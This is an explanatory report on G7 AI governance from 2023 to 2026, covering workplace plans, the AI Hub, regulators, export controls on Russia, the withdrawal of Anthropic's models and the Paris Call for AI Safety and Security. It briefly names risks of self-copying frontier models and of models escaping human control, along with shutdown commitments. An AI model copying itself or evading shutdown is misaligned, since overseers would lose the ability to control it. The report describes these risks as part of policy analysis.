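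Other entries are much older than the plan, including the EU's 1989 workplace safety directive and the consultation rights of German works councils. The United States reported that it was streamlining regulation to encourage AI development. The plan doesn't constrain anyone very much, since it accommodates both German works councils and American deregulation. The OECD and the ILO did not assess whether any of the measures worked, and called for evaluations.

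The G7 Research Group did score members, but on a related promise by the leaders, that AI would foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, put average compliance at 94%, with every member except France receiving full marks. The standard was again low. A member needed four "strong actions" in eleven months, which could include funding research or adding AI to school curricula.

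### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

Italy's industry ministry and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) jointly lead the Hub, which they opened in Rome in June 2025, a year after the Apulia summit. It belongs to the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for cooperation with Africa, and has 18 African partner countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Senegal, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi.

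So far the Hub has mainly delivered computing time. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered places to 20 companies ready to use large amounts of computing power and 100 at an earlier stage. More than 300 applied, and the Hub selected 120, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*, although UNDP puts the total at 130. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the partners announced 1.5 million hours of processing time for the selected companies. Cineca, the Italian computing centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, provided computing time, and Amazon and Microsoft gave cloud credits. The embassy values the computing support at more than $3 million.

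By June 2026 the start-ups had begun using these resources. The most specific example in UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) is Crane AI Labs, which used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. Another participant, Chestify AI Labs, has screened nearly 50,000 patients with its chest X-ray software, but UNDP does not say how much of that depended on the Hub. African companies also signed seven partnership agreements in Bologna that month. Under one of them, an Italian agricultural institute will test DeepLeaf's software for detecting crop diseases. It is too early to judge what the agreements will produce.

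The largest figures are only pledges. At the Nairobi forum, UNDP, the Hub and the African Development Bank began designing an initiative that they hope will attract up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. An Italian company, Harmonic Innovation Group, announced a venture fund with an initial €50 million, but UNDP reported no investments from it. Most of the named resources come from Italian institutions and two American companies, so the Hub looks more like an Italian and UN project with G7 endorsement than a jointly funded G7 programme.

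### Privacy and competition authorities

Two groups of regulators worked on generative AI alongside the leaders and ministers. The G7 countries' data protection authorities met in Tokyo in June 2023, four months before the leaders endorsed the code of conduct. In a joint statement, they stressed that existing privacy law applied to generative AI. Developers needed a legal basis for using personal data in training, especially data about children. They also had to limit the data they collected, protect models against attacks that extract personal information, be open about how they used data, and let people exercise rights such as correction and deletion.

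G7 competition authorities discussed generative AI at their Tokyo summit in November 2023. They were more specific in Rome in October 2024, warning that a few companies might control specialised chips, computing power, large datasets and expert staff. Companies that already dominated other digital markets could use that dominance to favour their own AI products. The authorities also warned that partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers might weaken competition, and that pricing software might help rivals collude.

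The G7 leaders at Apulia encouraged competition authorities to watch for problems in the AI industry and act early. In 2025 the authorities examined pricing algorithms, and at their 2026 summit they planned to return to computing power, data and talent, and also cover energy.

These joint statements are no more binding than a G7 communiqué, but the authorities that sign them can investigate companies under national or EU law and, depending on the country, order changes or impose fines. The duties they enforce are already law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Canada's main privacy act, for example, people can see and correct the data that a company holds about them. The British version of the GDPR also has a rule close to Francis's argument. According to the G7 compendium, people must be told when a solely automated decision seriously affects them, and can ask for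 a human to intervene.

Italy's data protection authority used such powers against OpenAI. At the end of March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, on the grounds that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The order came before the G7 authorities' first statement on generative AI, so these changes resulted from one national regulator's action rather than from that statement.

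### Canada's programme for adoption

On June 17, 2025, at Kananaskis in Alberta, the G7 leaders adopted a statement on "AI for prosperity" that dealt mainly with public services, small firms, energy and developing countries (G7, 2025).

Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and promised a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to work on obstacles to using AI in government. A new G7 AI Network would help governments expand successful projects and share open-source tools. The leaders acknowledged that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids, but they also wanted to use it to make energy systems more efficient. They asked ministers for a work plan by the end of the year.

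The statement's annex is a roadmap for AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms. The leaders promised to support access to computing power, exchange skilled workers and publish an adoption "blueprint". In 2024, 40% of firms with at least 250 employees in OECD countries used AI, but only 12% of those with 10 to 49 employees did.

Industry and digital ministers reported on the results in Montréal on December 9. They confirmed in their declaration (G7, 2025) that the network existed and had held its labs, while the catalogue of shared tools was still in development. They also published a toolkit for small firms that deploy AI. The energy plan also followed, since digital ministers were building on it by May 2026.

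Canada wrote the blueprint with contributions from the other members, and the ministers endorsed its approach in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025). They identified five obstacles for small firms: infrastructure, planning and leadership, skills, finance, and uncertainty about rules. Under their recommendations, small firms could, for instance, buy AI licences and cloud access together or share specialist staff, and chambers of commerce and local development banks could combine funding with advice.

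The ministers attached no joint budget to these recommendations, so the money has to come from national programmes. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists "existing and planned" investments that fit the roadmap, including $174 million over three years for Canadian adoption programmes. Some of this spending would presumably have happened without the G7.

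### Retreat or correction

The change in vocabulary between 2023 and 2025 is easy to trace.

| Text | The AI the G7 wants | Main points on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, October 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Weapons, hacking and self-copying models; testing before and after release |
| Apulia communiqué, June 2024 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Risks to human rights and jobs; cooperation between AI institutes; reporting framework |
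| Kananaskis statement, June 2025 | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | "Negative externalities", energy demand, job security, exclusion of poorer countries |
| Montréal declaration, December 2025 | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Risk-based approaches by sector; guidance for small firms; clearer use of companies' reports |

At Kananaskis, the leaders used the word "safe" only when naming the 2024 action plan on work. They also referred to "negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on other people, which could cover almost anything from pollution to a catastrophe. They kept the Hiroshima code and promised to raise awareness of its reporting framework, but now presented it mainly as a way to build customers' trust.

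In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025), analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, described the summit as part of a wider move away from safety. The British and American AI safety institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the EU had withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability. Shamir and Khullar argued that G7 countries could have worked together on testing models, company disclosures and AI-enabled attacks without giving up any competitive advantage. They also noted that Canada and the United Kingdom had agreed on a partnership between their institutes, so some safety cooperation continued between individual governments.

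Others saw a welcome turn towards practical work. In *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*, CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, described a shift from broad declarations to more concrete action. The G7 Research Group's legal director praised the summit's "concrete, actionable initiatives" (Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*). The ministers argued in Montréal that the benefits of AI depend on its widespread use, especially by small firms. None of them claimed that earlier presidencies had paid too much attention to safety.

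The smaller number of commitments supports the idea of a narrower and more practical agenda. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, counted 150 commitments at Kananaskis in 2025, compared with 469 at Apulia and 653 at Hiroshima. Nearly half of the 150 concerned the digital economy. The AI, quantum and digital commitments were fairly undemanding, and the G7 Research Group put average compliance with them at 91%, with American compliance at 84%.

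Shamir and Khullar give the better account of what was lost. A network of officials and a toolkit for small firms are useful, but they do not address the dangers the G7 listed in 2023, and the leaders could have continued both lines of work. The retreat had begun before Canada's presidency. The leaders still used the word "safe" at Apulia, but the AI section of their communiqué omitted the code's specific warnings about weapons, hacking and self-copying models. Two of these warnings returned in May 2026, when the G7 digital ministers in Paris named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as possible misuses of AI.

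## 2022–2026: Export controls on Russia and the security of frontier models

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Companies that break them can face fines or prosecution, whereas the Hiroshima code carries no penalties. G7 governments have coordinated export controls against Russia since 2022. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, and the other G7 members lost access along with everyone else.

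### Coordinated controls on Russia

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send Russia a wide range of electronics, computers, telecommunications equipment, sensors and aircraft parts. It would refuse most applications. The other G7 members and the EU soon adopted similar measures. EU members followed an EU regulation and the other governments changed their national rules, but each government remains responsible for licensing its own exporters and punishing violations.

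The United States gave its partners a practical reason to match its export controls. The American controls also cover goods made abroad with American technology, including many of the world's chips. Countries with substantially similar controls were exempt from this extension, so their companies could deal with their own authorities instead of the US Commerce Department. South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan later joined, and the coalition grew to nearly 40 economies.

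The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom then drew up a shorter Common High Priority List of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons, based partly on components that investigators had recovered in Ukraine. The February 2024 version has 50 customs codes in four tiers. The top tier has four codes for integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips. The lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, capacitors, ball bearings, optical sights and machine tools. Customs codes are broad, and the one for processors, for example, covers chips for both washing machines and missiles.

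In February 2023 the G7 leaders set up an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, through which officials exchange information on evasion. In September 2024 a group of export control officials issued the G7's first joint guidance for exporters, which lists high-risk goods, warning signs and screening tools.

### One chip and its route to Russia

The Texas Instruments TMS320F28335 is a small processor for controlling motors and power equipment. Investigators have found it in the flight computers of Shahed-136 drones, an Iranian design that Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities. The processor falls under customs code 8542.31, which is in the top tier of the list.

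A distributor that receives an order for this chip should match the chip to its code, ask who will use it and for what, and check the buyer's name and address against sanctions lists. It should ask more questions if the buyer is a trading company founded after February 2022 with no website and a sudden interest in listed goods, or if the buyer will not name the final user. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the distributor should refuse the sale.

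Evasion usually begins with a buyer who passes these checks. The distributor sells to a reseller, the reseller sells to a small trading company in Hong Kong or mainland China, and the trading company ships the chips to a Russian importer. Traders have also routed chips through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. Each sale can look ordinary, and after two or three sales the manufacturer no longer knows where its chips are. When a government blacklists a trading company, the owners can register another.

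The controls have raised Russia's costs more clearly than they have cut its supplies. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the controls. According to American officials, about 90% of Russia's microelectronics that year came from China, made there or re-exported. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere. Russia therefore gets fewer goods than the import values suggest.

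The problem persisted in November 2026, when G7 foreign ministers meeting in Paris condemned China for supplying Russia with dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses. In the FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), they also promised to keep coordinating sanctions closely. This coordination has gaps. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, by Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, reported that the United States had temporarily waived sanctions on Russian oil and gas before the June summit to ease an energy shortage.

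The controls on Russia target chips, electronics and machinery, not AI models.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, three days before the Évian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic had to suspend access for all its customers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The government cited national security but did not specify the concern.

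Mythos was already a sensitive subject. Anthropic had developed it to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them, but attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. The head of the G7 Research Group said the model had shocked all the leaders by showing how vulnerable their military, government and private networks were (Kirton 2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*).

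In 2022 the United States had exempted governments that adopted controls like its own, but this time it made no exception for allies. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. The suspension ended on July 1, after less than three weeks, but the United States kept the power it had used to impose it.

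### The lunch at Évian

G7 leaders devoted a working lunch to AI on June 17, the last day of the summit. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. France also invited the heads of smaller developers: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. According to Kirton, G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business figures only once before, when they met internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

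Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, interpreted the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on American companies. The governments' plans support this reading. The European Commission had just proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. Canada had announced a plan to help medium-sized powers develop alternatives to the largest AI companies. On his way to the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the Anthropic order showed the need to "build out and diversify".

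None of these plans could replace the American models quickly, so the same governments also asked for access to those models. Macron, whose government had begun moving civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service, said after the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. She also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly.

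Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Altman suggested an international forum for testing models. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada supported the coalition and that the lunch produced no binding commitments. The account of the coalition proposal comes from two anonymous CNBC sources. If it is right, Anthropic was asking the US government to lead only five days after the government had taken Anthropic's best models offline. The company may have preferred agreed rules to sudden government orders.

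Cohere, by contrast, had a commercial interest in "sovereign AI" partnerships, in which customers own their models and data and use local computing power. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wanted to extend these partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7.

### "Trusted partners" and the leaders' statement

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme as a way around the American restrictions. It would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to the Reuters report in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The United States would have kept control of its models while sparing chosen allies another complete cut-off. Those allies would have been better off than under the June order, but still dependent on American permission.

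The scheme does not seem to have gone beyond discussion. The leaders left it out of their economic statement, and in mid-July Bitter still described it only as a reported initiative. By then the models were available again and the need was less urgent. No government appears to have published conditions for joining or a list of partners, and the signatories of the Paris Call in November did not mention it.

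The statement itself, from the G7, is mostly about growth, energy and trade imbalances. One paragraph covers frontier AI, and its requests are modest:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should involve financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
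- The G7 cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, should share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant G7 groups.

The leaders set no deadline and did not ask anyone to report back. In a passage on energy and other commodities in the same statement, they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but they did not extend the principle to AI models.

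Digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total at Évian than at Kananaskis the year before, but Bitter argues that their greater substance made up for this. That substance is hard to see in this paragraph of the summit's text. The summit's main contribution on AI was probably to bring the leaders and the companies together while the question of access was urgent. Even so, the text was more than many officials had expected. Bertuzzi and colleagues reported that European officials had doubted they could agree on joint statements on the most contentious subjects, but the summit produced nine joint statements.

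### From "secure AI" to loss of control

On May 29, two weeks before the Anthropic order, the digital ministers made secure AI the first priority of their declaration in Paris. They traced the risks to design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to addressing them. They did not discuss systems that might escape human control.

The G7 ministers' plans were mainly technical. They would start discussions with the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. National experts would exchange techniques for detecting AI-generated content. France contributed a free "meta-detector", which runs several detection tools on the same content so that users can compare the results.

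In September, amid growing public alarm about the dangers of AI, Canada proposed a more ambitious measure, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on September 22 that he had discussed the board with his G7 counterparts that day. He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis.

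The comparison is only partly apt because the Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators and recommends standards but does not inspect individual banks. A board that evaluated individual models would need technical staff, access to unreleased systems, and the cooperation of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Solomon did not say whether the board could delay a release.

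The digital ministers met again, online, on October 20. France, which held the presidency, then issued a chair's statement, a summary that the other members did not have to adopt. The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

France went further than the ministers had in May. Alongside cybersecurity problems, it listed unintended behaviour by frontier models that could lead to a loss of control, and it repeated the ministers' earlier warnings about misuse. The ministers discussed how developers could find and reduce these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They saw a need for a common approach to sharing information on risks and incidents.

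They preferred existing bodies for the practical work, such as the network of evaluators and the international standards organisations, and named the Hiroshima reporting framework as a basis for further work. Cooperation with developers would remain voluntary. Using existing arrangements suited Japan, which could contribute a framework it had started instead of competing for influence over a new institution.

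The new idea was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, especially if a serious and fast-moving problem arose with a frontier model. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject:

| Group | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Digital ministries |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber expert group | Financial supervisors, finance ministries and central banks |
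| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign ministries' track |

If attackers used a model to break into banks in several countries, for example, all four groups might have a role, but none could direct the others. A high-level group could at least bring the right officials together quickly. The ministers considered creating one but did not decide to do so.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, many by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. France held the G7 presidency at the time, but the Paris Call is not a G7 text, and most of the governments that signed it are outside the G7.

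The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments, researchers and developers together commit to:

- establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control
- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public collection
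- comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under official oversight and with independent evaluation
- share information and develop early warnings of serious incidents

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and work on clear internal governance with independent oversight. They must be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm.

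Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards but make no specific promise to prevent it.

The published lists of signatories differ because the call stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only two G7 countries, Canada and France. The Dutch list, published on November 10, adds Japan and the United Kingdom:

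- **Signed:** Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom
- **Not on the list:** Germany, Italy and the United States

On November 11, Ziegler (2026) still reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. The report matches the earlier list and may be based on it. Takaichi had brought AI to the G7 in 2016 as communications minister.

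The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The later Dutch text adds verification, as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Macron announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta did not, and neither did Google, although Hassabis had argued for international rules at Évian.

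CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Under the text, a developer must be able to shut down a model but decides for itself when a shutdown is necessary. If two companies found the same dangerous ability in testing, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either breaking its promise. The Hiroshima code has the same gap. The commitment on safety standards could narrow it, but only in countries whose authorities set such limits themselves.
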